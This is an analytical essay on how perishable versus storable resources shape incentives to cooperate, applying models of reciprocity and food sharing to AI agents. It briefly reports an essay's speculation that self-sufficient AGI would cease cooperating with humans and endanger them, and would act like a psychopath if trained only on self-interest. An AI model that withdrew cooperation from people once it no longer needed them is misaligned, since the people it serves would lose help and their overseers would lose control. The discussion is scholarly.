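# Perishable resources, hoarding and the incentives for artificial agents to cooperate

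## The argument that cooperation depends on resources that spoil

Animals and people often share food that they could not finish before it spoiled, and they are usually hungry again soon afterwards. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have used these two facts to help explain why unrelated individuals cooperate. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent, a program that takes its own actions to pursue goals, might keep its wealth without loss and never go hungry. If spoilage and hunger are a large part of why people and animals help one another, such an agent would have less reason to help anyone.

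Two unrelated foragers live near each other. One has killed a large animal and has more meat than she can eat before it rots. The other has caught nothing. The first forager loses very little by giving some meat away, and the second gains a great deal. Next week their luck may be reversed. If meat kept forever, the first forager could eat the leftovers next week, so giving them away would be a real loss. She would also have less need of a neighbour who might feed her in a bad week, because she could eat what she had stored.

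Meat that rots is a *perishable resource*, a good that loses its value if the forager does not use it soon. Meat that keeps is a *durable resource*, which she can store with little or no loss. Hunger is a *recurring need* because it returns however well she ate yesterday. *Hoarding* means keeping a stock beyond her present use instead of eating, sharing or trading it. The term is not a criticism, and hoarding may be sensible for the forager whose meat never spoils. In most of the formal models, *cooperation* means that one individual accepts a loss so that another benefits.

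### Reciprocity and the c/b rule

Those models usually reduce an act of help to two numbers, the cost c to the helper and the benefit b to the receiver. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the most basic version. Two players decide simultaneously whether to help each other. If both help, each gets b − c. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −c and the other gets b. As long as b is larger than c, both players prefer mutual help to no help, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Selfish players who play only once therefore don't help each other.

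In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers proposed how taking a risk to help someone else could benefit the helper. He imagined a drowning man who has an even chance of dying if nobody helps, and a passer-by who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning by jumping in. If this happens only once, the passer-by takes a risk and gains nothing. But if their positions are later reversed and the first man returns the help, each has exchanged an even chance of death for two much smaller risks that total about one in ten.

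Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton formalized the idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). In their model, a player who helps gives up c to provide the other with b, and the two players meet again after each round with probability w. Tit for tat helps in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both use it each earn b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who never helps gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Tit for tat therefore does better when (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than b, which simplifies to w > c/b. Under the same condition, tit for tat also does better than a strategy that alternates between refusing and helping.

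In *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007) write the rule as c/b < q, where c is the cost of giving, b is the benefit of receiving, and q is the probability that someone who gives now will receive the benefit later as a result. Hamilton's earlier rule for help between relatives has the same form, with the degree of relatedness in place of q. Both q and relatedness are usually well below 1, so the benefit has to be much larger than the cost. Whitlock and colleagues prefer the term *reciprocity* to Trivers's "reciprocal altruism", arguing that a giver who comes out ahead over a lifetime has not, strictly speaking, been altruistic. Reciprocity in this sense means giving help at a cost and gaining because help is later returned.

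To apply the rule to the foragers with invented numbers, suppose a meal is worth 1 to anyone who is hungry. A spare meal is then worth, to the forager who holds it, the chance that she will eat it on a day when she is hungry. If the meat will rot by tomorrow night, that chance might be 5 per cent, so c/b is 0.05 and she gains by feeding any neighbour who is more than 5 per cent likely to return the favour. If the meat keeps for ever, the chance might be 90 per cent, so she gains only if the neighbour is more than 90 per cent likely to return the favour, and few neighbours are. Storage can also reduce b, because a neighbour who has stored food gains less from a gift.

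### The four premises

The argument about artificial agents extends this comparison from meat to anything an agent might own. It seems to have no single author, and the version below combines parts from several literatures.

Premise 1: Giving pays where a surplus is worth little to its holder and the holder will later be in need.

Premise 2: A lasting stock removes much of that gain, because its owner can insure itself against bad luck.

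Premise 3: Artificial agents can store value without loss and have no recurring needs.

Premise 4: Nothing else gives artificial agents an equal reason to cooperate.

Conclusion: Artificial agents have a weaker incentive to cooperate than people and animals have.

Premise 1 has good support in theory, but the support is for *diminishing returns*, which is slightly different from spoilage. Whitlock and colleagues explain that a giver loses little when each further unit of a resource benefits its holder less than the one before. If an animal's prospects rose in a straight line with its food supply, a mouthful would be worth the same to a full animal as to a starving one, c would equal b, and giving could never produce a net benefit. If the line flattens towards the top, a full animal loses little by giving up food that a hungry one badly needs. Vampire bats, which share blood with roost-mates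 that failed to feed, are the standard example. A surplus can be nearly worthless to its owner because it will rot or simply because the owner has too much. Someone with a thousand tins of beans owns a durable resource but would hardly miss the last tin. Durability therefore makes giving a real sacrifice only while the owner still has a good use for what she keeps.

The argument also needs the second half of premise 1, that the holder will later be in need. A rich giver who will never be hungry may lose little by giving, but she also has little to gain from a future favour. An agent without recurring needs could be in the same position even if everything it owned spoiled overnight.

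Premise 2 is a claim about degree, and whether it is true depends largely on how strongly "much" is read. A stock can be too small to last through a long run of bad luck, or thieves can take it. Premise 3 combines two claims, one of which can be true while the other is false. An agent might hold money for years and still need computing time every hour, and unused computing time can't be stored.

Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to refute, because a single strong reason of another kind to cooperate would be enough. *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, the middle part of an essay on whether AI systems and humans could come to share a moral code, suggests several such reasons. Agents with almost any objective gain from protection against harm, since it lets them pursue that objective undisturbed. They also gain from trade and the division of labour, because money and computing power are useful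 for most purposes. In the essay's example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips can buy steel from an agent that wants only profit. That trade doesn't depend on hunger or on steel spoiling. However, the essay assumes that cooperation leaves the group better off. It does not show that a particular AI agent would gain more from trading with others than from doing without them, which is the point in dispute.

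The argument also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form, that there is no cooperation without decay, is hard to defend. The c/b rule contains no term for decay, so cooperation can arise from anything that makes helping a small loss to the giver and a large gain to the receiver, provided that enough of the help is returned. In Trivers's own example, a passer-by jumps into a river to rescue someone, which involves neither a surplus nor anything that spoils. The weak form holds that storage lowers the gain from one kind of cooperation, the exchange of surpluses between partners who take turns being in need. This follows from the rule if storage raises c or lowers b and does not raise the chance of return by enough to compensate. But the weak form does not establish how large the loss is, and it implies nothing about defence, trade or joint work.

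### Who has made the argument about AI

Writers on AI have put forward parts of the argument, usually without the part about spoilage. The title closest to it is *AI Systems Have No Hunger*, a thread begun on 29 March 2026 on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It starts from the fact that an organism must take in more energy than it uses or die. The opening post argues that current AI systems face nothing similar, since a model loses nothing by answering a question, and that they are therefore capable but "structurally indifferent to the value of their own responses".

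The author, a self-described outsider and no engineer, proposes giving agents a substitute for hunger. Each agent would hold a balance of "I-Coins" and spend some on every answer to a user. It would earn coins when other agents read its answers and paid for good ones from their own balances. Judging others would also cost coins, but it would make the judge more visible and so more likely to be judged and paid. The platform would promote agents whose balance stayed between 90 and 110 per cent, and demote both underperformers and hoarders. When an agent's balance reached zero, the platform would permanently delete it and open its data to the others. The author expects this system to produce efficiency and self-monitoring, and possibly empathy, reasoning that agents that experience scarcity would have something in common with humans.

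This is the second half of premise 3, but the post draws a different conclusion from it. The post is mainly about careless work and missing empathy, and it does not argue that agents which can store value have less reason to cooperate. Its design is still interesting because I-Coins do not rot, so the rule against hoarders has to provide some of the limit on hoarding that decay places on meat.

Scarcity might not make such agents kinder, since hungry animals fight over food as well as share it. A reply of 5 April in the thread *AI Systems Have No Hunger* asked whether the simulated world should contain cooperators and mates as well as adversaries and a hostile environment. In an earlier answer to critics, posted on 30 March, the author had relied on human users instead. They would choose which agents to spend coins on, and an agent that nobody chose would decline however well it did with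 its peers. The author granted in the same post that dormancy or quarantine would probably be safer engineering than deletion, but insisted that permanent death was central to the design. By 13 April the author was repeating that AI lacks "metabolic pressure" and looking for someone to build a closed trial with hundreds of agents. The thread has no trial results to draw on, so it supplies hypotheses but no evidence for them.

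*Morality as Cooperation Part III* states the weak form more fully, under the heading of self-sufficiency. It argues that humans can flourish and reproduce only in groups, whereas most nations have enough resources to survive alone. Isolation made North Korea and Tokugawa Japan poorer, but both lasted. The essay infers that the more self-sufficient a nation becomes, the less it will care to cooperate with others, and it applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Humans and AGI will probably keep cooperating while humans still provide something of economic value, such as the upkeep of data centres. If the human share of the economy falls below some threshold, the danger to humanity rises sharply.

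Here the cause is independence in general, and a lasting stock is only one source of it. The essay treats the link between self-sufficiency and isolation as a reasonable assumption and illustrates it with two hermit kingdoms, so the evidence is thin. Its discussion of war also partly offsets the argument, because fighting is so expensive that even countries that do not trade have a reason to leave each other alone.

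In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge asks under what conditions cooperative values evolve. The list includes roughly equal power, interactions from which both sides can gain, memory and reputation, and good communication, but not hunger or spoilage. Millidge does agree with the forum author that pressure matters, and traces kindness and friendship to competition, in which groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Millidge argues that slack mostly produces aimless drift.

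One of Millidge's worries about AI is close to premise 3. AI agents do not die and may pursue a single goal over very long periods. An agent that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two humans, who want many things at different times. But Millidge also suspects that AI agents could cooperate better than people. They might read one another's internal states, which would make cheating hard, or even merge into one agent with joint goals. If either is possible, premise 4 is doubtful, because these aids to cooperation do not depend on need.

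### Incentives and dispositions

The conclusion drawn from the four premises is only about incentives. An agent has an *incentive* to cooperate when cooperating serves its own goals, and a *disposition* to cooperate when it tends to do so whether or not it gains. In animals, natural selection links the two. A bat that feeds a roost-mate need not calculate anything. If giving helped its ancestors survive and breed, it may have inherited the habit.

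AI agents' cooperation depends less on what they get in return, because developers decide what training rewards and can reward help that doesn't benefit the agent, such as help with someone's taxes. So AI agents could be helpful even if the conclusion is true. The conclusion matters most for agents that cooperate only when they benefit. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* compares such agents to psychopaths, who behave well towards others for as long as they benefit from it, and predicts that AGI will resemble psychopaths if its training appeals only to self-interest.

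According to the essay, empathy built directly into agents probably would not last, because agents that lost it through mutation or hacking would outcompete those that kept it. Human empathy has survived a very long period of selection, though, and the essay's explanation is that people avoid and punish those who lack it. If that is right, kindness lasts where others make it advantageous, so incentives matter in the long run even for agents with good dispositions. These incentives can differ from the forager's. At present, developers choose which models to keep and customers choose which to use, and both have reason to prefer models that help them.

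## When giving away a surplus pays

Premise 1 rests on the c/b rule, which doesn't specify how small c has to be in practice or how likely a return is when the gift is food. Whitlock and colleagues built a model to answer both questions and to explain why there is evidence of reciprocity in grooming and in alliances between unrelated animals but very little in food sharing. They argue that reciprocal food sharing requires two animals' fortunes to reverse often, which seldom happens in nature.

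### What one more meal is worth

The model starts from the curve that relates an animal's food supply to its *fitness*, roughly its expected number of offspring. The slope at any point is the fitness that one more mouthful would add. If the curve is a straight line, the fitness the giver loses (c) equals the fitness the recipient gains (b). Since the chance of a return can't exceed 1, the giver can't expect to get back more than it lost, so sharing cannot evolve by reciprocity, however good the animals' memories are.

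When each extra unit of a resource adds less benefit than the last, the recipient of a gift can gain much more (b) than the giver loses (c). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal's chance of surviving the night is 20 per cent with no meals, 80 per cent after one, 95 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. An animal with three meals that gives one to an animal with none lowers its own chance by 3 points and raises the other's by 60, so b is 20 times c. If the giver had only one meal, giving it away would lower its own chance by 60 points, as much as it would raise the other's.

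Whitlock and colleagues describe the evidence on whether real curves flatten as mixed and incomplete. Studies of fruit flies, a bushcricket and vampire bats support a flattening curve. In other species, the range of food amounts that animals encounter may be so narrow that the curve is nearly straight across it.

Even with a flattening curve, giving benefits the giver only if it is later in need, as premise 1 requires, and its partner has food to spare by then. The giver must therefore move down the curve and its partner must move up.

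### The model step by step

Whitlock and colleagues simplify the curve to two positions. A *high-status* animal is on a flat part, where a meal is worth little, and a *low-status* animal is on a steep part. An animal has high status with probability g. Between rounds, a high-status animal drops to low status with probability d, and a low-status animal rises with probability u. (The paper uses longer symbols for d and u.) Gifts do not affect these changes. Pairs form at random and stay together until one partner dies or leaves, and each animal survives and stays for another round with probability s.

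Three inherited strategies compete. An *altruist* gives whenever it has high status and its partner has low status. A *cheater* never gives. A *discriminator* gives like an altruist unless it remembers that its partner refused to give in the previous round, when their statuses were reversed. It remembers a refusal with probability m.

Suppose that almost every animal is a discriminator and a single cheater appears. In any round, an animal has probability g(1 − g) of being in a position to give, and the same probability of being in a position to receive. This factor multiplies every gain and loss, so it drops out of the comparison. The cheater saves c in every round. In the first round it loses nothing, because its partner knows nothing about it. In each later round it loses b with probability mf, where f is the chance that a pair now at high and low status had the opposite statuses in the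 previous round. The partner can hold a refusal against the cheater only in that case, because otherwise the cheater had no opportunity to refuse.

Both animals remain for another round with probability s², so a partnership lasts 1/(1 − s²) rounds on average, of which s²/(1 − s²) come after the first. The cheater's total saving is therefore c/(1 − s²), and its total loss is s²bmf/(1 − s²). Discriminators do better than the cheater when the loss is larger than the saving, which simplifies to

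c/b < s²mf.

The right-hand side is the chance that a partner returns a gift in the next round. It replaces q, the chance of a return in the general rule, with separate terms for survival, memory and reversal of fortune.

If the two partners' fortunes change independently, the paper's formula for f is

f = [gd / (gd + (1 − g)(1 − u))] × [(1 − g)u / (g(1 − d) + (1 − g)u)].

The first bracket is the chance that the animal now at low status had high status a round ago, and the second is the chance that the animal now at high status had low status then. When the share of high-status animals in the population is steady, the formula reduces to f = du.

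### How often fortunes have to reverse

The required ratio of b to c rises steeply as the animals change status less often, because both have to change in the same interval, which makes f the product of two probabilities. Suppose g = 0.5, s = 0.95 and m = 0.9. If each animal changes status half the time, f is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and s²mf is about 0.20, so b must be about 5 times c. If each changes status a tenth of the time, f is 0.01 and s²mf is about 0.008, so b must be about 123 times c. These figures are calculated from the formula in Whitlock and colleagues' paper, which does not report them.

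Luck that changes half the time is equivalent to a fresh coin toss every round. When rounds are independent like this, f equals g(1 − g), which is at most 0.25. An animal that fails to find food on one night in ten, independently of the night before, has an f of 0.09, so with the same s and m the benefit must be about 14 times the cost. A benefit much less than 5 times the cost could be enough only for animals whose luck tends to alternate.

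Decay and hunger affect the condition only through its other quantities. Spoilage lowers c and storage raises it, as with the foragers' meat. Recurring need raises d, because an animal that has eaten well tonight could easily need food tomorrow. Storage lowers d, because it lets a lucky animal stay at high status. If storage cut d from 0.5 to 0.1 and left u at 0.5, f would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and b would have to be about 25 times c, even if c stayed the same.

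Perishability alone does not produce reversals. An animal that every day finds more perishable food than it can eat has a d close to zero, so others almost never have a chance to repay it. Two animals whose food never spoils might still meet the condition if their needs swing sharply from week to week and the swings are large compared with their stocks.

For giving to be worthwhile, one partner must also have a surplus when another is short. Whitlock and colleagues point out that when a seasonal shortage affects everyone equally, nobody has a surplus to give. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, which models livestock gifts among Maasai herders in East Africa, similarly concludes that when everyone is in need at the same time, neither giving according to need nor keeping track of debts is likely to be worthwhile, except among close relatives.

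Lasting inequality makes reciprocity harder still. In a version of the model with two kinds of animal, the condition has to hold separately for each kind. Suppose luck is independent from round to round, and one partner is rich 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The chance that the usually rich partner is poor while the other is rich is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. With the same survival and memory as before, the usually rich partner gains from the arrangement only if its benefit is at least about 31 times its cost, so that partner is the one likely to withdraw. For the other, a ratio of 2 is enough.

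### Why the model predicts little reciprocal sharing

Even where discriminators can resist a cheater, they may never become common. A lone discriminator among cheaters gives food to strangers and gets nothing back. With f = 0.25 and a benefit to the recipient 10 times the giver's loss, the paper's formula implies that discriminators must make up about 44 per cent of the population before selection favours them over cheaters.

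*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* tested one way past this obstacle, which was to start populations with a genotype for unconditional helping and see whether conditional helping would evolve from it. When partners were unrelated, selection rapidly reduced helping in all 10 populations before any of it became conditional. Whitlock and colleagues modelled two fixed states rather than simulated robots, so the similar result suggests that their simplifications are not the only cause of the difficulty.

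*Kin selection* favours help to relatives because they carry many of the same genes. By Hamilton's rule, it favours a gift to a full sibling whenever b is more than twice c. Unlike reciprocity, it does not require the siblings' fortunes to reverse, the giver to survive, or anyone to remember the gift. An old animal that can no longer breed can feed a young relative for years without getting anything back. Whitlock and colleagues therefore conclude that kin selection should produce food sharing much more often than reciprocity does. In 2007, they counted only the chimpanzee and the vampire bat as well-supported cases of reciprocal food sharing outside humans, with kinship explaining part of the sharing in both.

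Reputation can replace direct repayment. If animals meet a new partner each round and refuse to help those known to have refused others, a former giver who goes hungry can be helped by anyone who happens to be well fed. Only the giver's fortunes have to change, not the original recipient's as well. When animals switch between hungry and well fed a tenth of the time, the recipient's benefit must be about 23 times the giver's loss, instead of 123 times under direct repayment. But this arrangement is fragile, because once cheaters have disappeared, animals that help everyone do as well as those that refuse cheaters. They can then spread by chance, which lets cheaters return.

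Whitlock and colleagues also identify a case that requires no reversal. If two animals hold different foods, each can have plenty of one and little of the other, and both can gain by trading on the same day. They can still gain when the food doesn't perish, so the model's pessimistic conclusion about sharing does not extend to trade.

### What longer memory changes

The discriminators remember only the previous round, and the authors acknowledge that this makes reciprocity less advantageous. They expect longer memory to help, but say the result would still depend on how often status changes within the remembered period.

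An extreme case, which they did not calculate, shows how much it would help. Suppose that discriminators never forget a refusal and never again help a partner who has refused once, so a cheater loses every later gift from a partner it refuses. Let p be the chance that each animal changes status in a round, with g = 0.5. After t rounds, partners who started at opposite statuses have swapped places with probability [(1 − (1 − 2p)^t)/2]² and are in their original places with probability [(1 + (1 − 2p)^t)/2]². Giving is worthwhile if the gifts a discriminator can expect to receive are worth more than those it can expect to make, including the present one, with each round weighted by the chance that the partnership lasts that long. The table compares the two kinds of memory for s = 0.95, assuming memory never fails within its span.

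| Chance of changing status each round | Benefit needed per unit of cost, one-round memory | Benefit needed per unit of cost, lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | about 11,000 | 77 |

The requirement of more than 100 to 1 in the middle row comes mostly from the one-round memory. These partnerships last about ten rounds on average, which is often long enough for two animals to change places if each has a one-in-ten chance of changing every round. Where status changes once in a hundred rounds, most partnerships end first, so the condition is very demanding even with perfect memory. A stock that covers a few bad days might therefore do little harm to reciprocity between animals that remember each other well, but one that outlasts the partnership would do much more. The last column is a best case, since real animals make mistakes and never forgiving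 a mistake would be harmful.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) examines milder punishment in games where each player can help in every round. If players remember the last n rounds, each refusal in memory has to reduce the other player's rate of helping by c/(nb). A refusal stays in memory for n rounds, so the refuser loses n × b × c/(nb) = c, exactly what it saved by not helping. Longer memory spreads the same total punishment over more rounds. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), strategies with two rounds of memory reached the highest possible payoff in almost all the games studied, and rates of cooperation in the donation game stayed high at a cost of 0.997 for a benefit of 1. Such a narrow margin is possible partly because players in these games never have to wait for help until they are poor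 and their partner is rich. That wait is the obstacle that matters for sharing a surplus, so these results show only how far reciprocity can go in general.

Taking turns may itself hinder cooperation. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) let one player act before the other in each round and found that this generally made cooperation harder to sustain. In their evolving populations, players cooperated 13 per cent of the time in a fixed environment with low benefits and 28 per cent in one with high benefits. The rate rose to 48 per cent when cooperation improved the environment and refusal degraded it, because a player who refused then also damaged its own prospects.

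*Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (Leimar and Bshary, 2024) presents a model much closer to food sharing. It replaces one-round memory with two running records: the strength of the bond between two animals, which grows with each act of help, and the balance of food given and received. Gifts can be of any size. Each night an animal either finds food or fails, and one of average quality needs help on about one day in ten. The survival cost of giving starts small and accelerates, while the benefit of receiving starts large and levels off, so both follow the flattening curve.

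Helping evolved in this model even though partners were unrelated. In groups of 24 divided among six resting places, animals lived substantially longer than they would have without help. The amount they gave a partner closely but not exactly matched the amount they received from it, with a correlation of 0.77. When all 24 shared a single resting place, helping fell almost to zero. Animals with many possible partners evolved to start new relationships readily, which reduced how much selection favoured giving to each partner. A long memory therefore makes reciprocal sharing possible when luck changes nightly, but sharing also seems to require having few possible partners.

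Observers may also have missed reciprocity by looking for it over too short a period. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, argues that reciprocity looks rare outside humans mainly because researchers came to equate it with tit for tat, so they tested whether an animal responds immediately to a single partner's last act. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, used 20 years of records on superb starlings in Kenya, where non-breeding birds help breeders feed and defend their young. Most birds switched between breeding and helping more than once in their lives, so a bird that helped in one season could need help in another.

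Among 528 pairs in which reciprocal help was possible, Earl and colleagues observed it in 142, with an average gap of 272 days. After allowing for kinship, they found that the rate of helping was 169 per cent higher in reciprocating pairs than in the others. The records cannot show what the birds remember, and some of the help was guarding a nest rather than sharing surplus food. Still, birds can reciprocate help a season or more later, and a short study would probably have missed this. The scarcity of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence that reciprocal food sharing is rare, although this does not show that it is common.

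### Giving that does not depend on a remembered debt

Whitlock and colleagues assume that a gift has no effect on the receiver's later status or chance of survival. That is a large simplification for food, since a starving partner may not survive to help next time. In *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing*, Mazzolini and Celani (2019) make the partner's health the reason to give. In each round, one of two players gathers food and either splits it equally or keeps the larger part. A player who gets less than a minimum ration becomes too weak to gather. Each player tries only to maximize its own food and decides based on the other's health, with no memory of what the other did before.

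Because payoffs are counted in food, the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, a case that the c/b rule excludes. Sharing can still benefit the giver, because a healthy partner may be the next to find food. If both players are equally likely to be the gatherer, an equal split is better than keeping everything when the chance of another round is above two thirds. If one player gathers 90 per cent of the time, that chance has to be above 91 per cent. In effect, this result still relies on a curve relating food to its benefit, since food affects health only through whether a player gets the minimum ration.

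Abundance can remove the reason to share. If a selfish gatherer keeps three quarters of the catch, sharing equally benefits it only when the catch contains at least two and fewer than four minimum rations. An equal split of fewer than two rations leaves both players too weak, while with four or more the partner stays healthy on its quarter, so the gatherer gains nothing by giving it half. Mazzolini and Celani speculate that something similar might help explain why human groups that can accumulate resources tend to be less equal, but they leave that to further modelling.

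Some models also don't require memory of particular partners. *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* (Barta, McNamara and colleagues, 2011) found that cooperation can evolve even in large groups when an animal's willingness to help anyone depends on an internal state, which changes with how its last anonymous partner treated it. The animal then doesn't need to recognize a cheater, which is what m measures in Whitlock and colleagues' condition.

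*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives a condition for when a partner is worth saving. Suppose two partners exchange help at a net gain of b − c a round, with probability w of another round. If one is about to die or go bankrupt, the other should give up a one-off amount a to save it whenever (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than a. With a net gain of 1 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, a rescue is worth up to 10, even if the partner never learns who rescued it. The rescuer needs the partner's future help, but not repayment for the rescue itself. If b falls to c or below, the partner is no longer worth saving on these grounds.

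## What a lasting stock does to the value of a partner

Saving a partner benefits a forager only if it will need help again, and a forager with a full store might not. *The Curse of Poverty and the Blessings of Wealth* (Blume and Ritzberger, 2014) models two foragers whose food never spoils, which allows the value of a partner to be compared with the value of a store.

Each day, each of the two foragers independently finds two units of food with probability p and otherwise finds nothing. She can give food to the other before eating one unit herself. If she has nothing to eat, she dies. Any leftover food stays in her store without loss. Each forager wants to live as long as possible, and a *very patient* one values a distant day almost as much as today. Vampire bats inspired the model, but Blume and Ritzberger are economists mainly interested in people, and they gave their foragers much better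 storage than a bat has.

A forager can protect herself against bad luck by drawing on her own stock, which is called *self-insurance*, or by *risk pooling*, which means sharing gains and losses with a partner so that one's good luck makes up for the other's bad luck. Premise 2 is that self-insurance removes much of the gain from risk pooling.

### Survival with and without storage

Suppose first that leftovers rot overnight, which is a change to the model, and that p is 0.6. A lone forager survives each day with probability 0.6, so she can expect 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 further days. Two foragers who share survive unless both fail, so their daily chance of survival is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and they can expect 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 further days. A partner makes her expected life three and a half times as long, and the giver loses nothing by sharing because the spare unit would have rotted.

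Now suppose that food keeps. A lone forager's stock rises by one unit on a good day and falls by one on a bad day. When p is above 0.5, good days outnumber bad ones in the long run, so she may build up a store so large that she never starves. If she starts with k units, Blume and Ritzberger's formula for very patient players gives her a chance of surviving for ever of

1 − ((1 − p)/p)^(k+1).

If two foragers start with k units each and share in the best possible way, the chance for each is

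1 − ((1 − p)/p)^(2k+2).

The table applies these formulas to p = 0.6.

| Units in each store at the start | Chance of surviving for ever, alone | Chance with optimal sharing | Gain from a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.802 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.912 | 0.992 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.9998 | almost 1 | 0.0002 |

Being able to store food is worth more here than having a partner. A lone forager who starts with no food but can store what she finds has a one-in-three chance of never starving. Two foragers who share but can't store anything are certain to starve eventually, because there will be a day when both find nothing.

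The gain from a partner rises slightly when each store goes from empty to one unit, then shrinks quickly as stocks grow. If a lone forager's chance of starving is x, a sharing pair's chance under the formulas is x², so the gain is x − x², which is largest when x is one half. Someone with an empty store is quite likely to starve even with help, which is why the first unit raises the gain. With 20 units each, a perfect partner lowers a forager's chance of starving by about one in 5,000.

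When p is below 0.5, everyone eventually starves, so we can compare foraging with and without storage by expected days of life. At p = 0.4 without storage, a lone forager expects 0.67 further days and a sharing one 1.78. With storage and an empty store at the start, the paper's formulas give 4 days whether or not the forager shares. Sharing doesn't raise the average here because somebody eventually eats every unit of food, so a gift only moves days of life from one forager to the other. If food rots, sharing adds days because a partner can eat food that would otherwise go to waste.

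### When the foragers would choose to share

A gain from sharing doesn't guarantee that both foragers will share. Blume and Ritzberger therefore looked for *equilibria*, arrangements in which neither forager can do better by changing only her own behavior. Never sharing is always an equilibrium, since giving to someone who will never give back is a pure loss. To test a sharing arrangement, they supposed that anyone who refuses to give keeps the food but must live alone from then on. This is the worst punishment available, so an arrangement that it can't sustain can't be sustained by any other punishment.

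Below p = 0.5, very patient foragers keep everything, however large their stores. Blume and Ritzberger explain that the partner will probably die too soon to return the favour. Their formula for expected life also suggests a simpler reason. At p = 0.4, one more unit of food adds 5 days to a forager's expected life, whether her store is empty or full. One day comes from eating the unit and four come from the food she finds while it keeps her going. The benefit therefore rises in a straight line with the amount of food, and Whitlock and colleagues found that sharing can't evolve by reciprocity in that case.

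Above p = 0.5, sharing can be an equilibrium even though nothing spoils. This refutes the strong form of the argument, that there is no cooperation without decay. Sharing is possible because each extra unit helps a forager less than the one before. At p = 0.6, each unit cuts a lone forager's chance of starving by a third, so the first few make a large difference and the twentieth makes almost none. A forager with a reasonable store therefore gives up little when she helps.

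A large stock makes a partner less valuable, but it also reduces how much a forager loses by giving a unit away, so sharing remains an equilibrium among the rich. Take two foragers with 20 units each. If one keeps a spare unit and lives alone afterwards, her chance of starving is about 1 in 7,500. If she continues to share, it is less than one in ten million. Sharing is still better, but the gain is tiny. The model ignores the effort of finding a partner and checking that she is honest, and even a little such effort could outweigh the gain. The result therefore supports the weak form of the argument, in which storage lowers the incentive to exchange surpluses without reversing it.

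Sharing breaks down when both stores are empty. Suppose p is 0.6 and one forager has just found two units while the other has found none. If the lucky one eats one unit and stores the other, she is alone with one unit and has a 0.556 chance of surviving for ever. If she gives the spare unit away, both stores stay empty, and her chance is again 0.556 even if they always share perfectly afterwards, so one stored unit is worth as much to her as an ideal partner. If she is even slightly impatient, she does better by keeping it, and her partner would have the same incentive the next time.

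As a result, the foragers share least when they need help most. At p = 0.6, two foragers who start with nothing have a survival chance of only 0.397 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.333 alone and 0.556 under optimal sharing, so they obtain less than a third of the possible gain. Two who start with 5 units each obtain almost all of it.

Blume and Ritzberger estimate that foragers who start with nothing lose about 22 per cent of the possible welfare when p is 0.75, although their formulas for the best equilibrium and the optimum imply 20 per cent. They also report a loss of about 75 per cent at p = 0.25. That figure does not fit their formulas for expected life, under which very patient foragers can expect one further day whether they share or not. Poor foragers in this model don't share, but on average this does not make them worse off.

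### Why patience is not enough

These failures are surprising because patience usually makes cooperation possible. The *folk theorems* of game theory concern games that repeat without changing. Roughly, they show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, trace these theorems to work in the 1970s and to a theorem Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986.

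In the donation game, a player who refuses to help saves c only once, but the help she loses later counts for more the more patient she is.

Storable food changes the first half of that comparison. A forager who refuses to give has one more unit in her store tomorrow, and it may save her life months later. The more she cares about the future, the more she values both her stock and her partner, so her patience doesn't determine which is worth more to her.

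A second difficulty is that the foragers can die. In 1995, Prajit Dutta extended the folk theorem to games whose circumstances change, provided that what players can achieve in the long run doesn't depend on where they start. Blume and Ritzberger explain in their slides on the same model, *The Blessing of Wealth The Curse of Poverty*, that their game breaks this condition. When p is above 0.5, long-run prospects depend on how much food each forager has now. When p is below 0.5, the only possible long-run average payoff is zero, because both foragers eventually die. Renault and Ziliotto point out that conditions like Dutta's exclude games in which play can end permanently in a better or a worse state. They give the extraction of exhaustible resources as an example of actions that can't be undone.

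### Stocks that can and cannot change hands

Blume and Ritzberger analysed two kinds of store. In the first, a forager can give away only food she found that day, because anything she keeps becomes part of her, like body fat, or is hard to sell, like specialized machinery. In the second, she can give away stored food at any time.

When the two stores are equal, both versions have the same best equilibrium. They differ when one forager is rich and the other has nothing. Suppose that p is 0.6 and that one has 4 units and the other none. Alone, their chances of surviving for ever are 0.87 and 0.33. If stocks can't change hands, the foragers can share on days when both have something in store, but the poor one must first survive a hunt without help. Their chances are then 0.91 and 0.45. If stocks can change hands, the rich forager can give the poor one something to eat before they hunt, and each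 has a chance of 0.88. (These figures are calculated from the model.)

Transferable wealth therefore helps the poor forager a great deal. The rich forager does slightly better than she would alone, but she would do even better if nobody could ask for part of her store.

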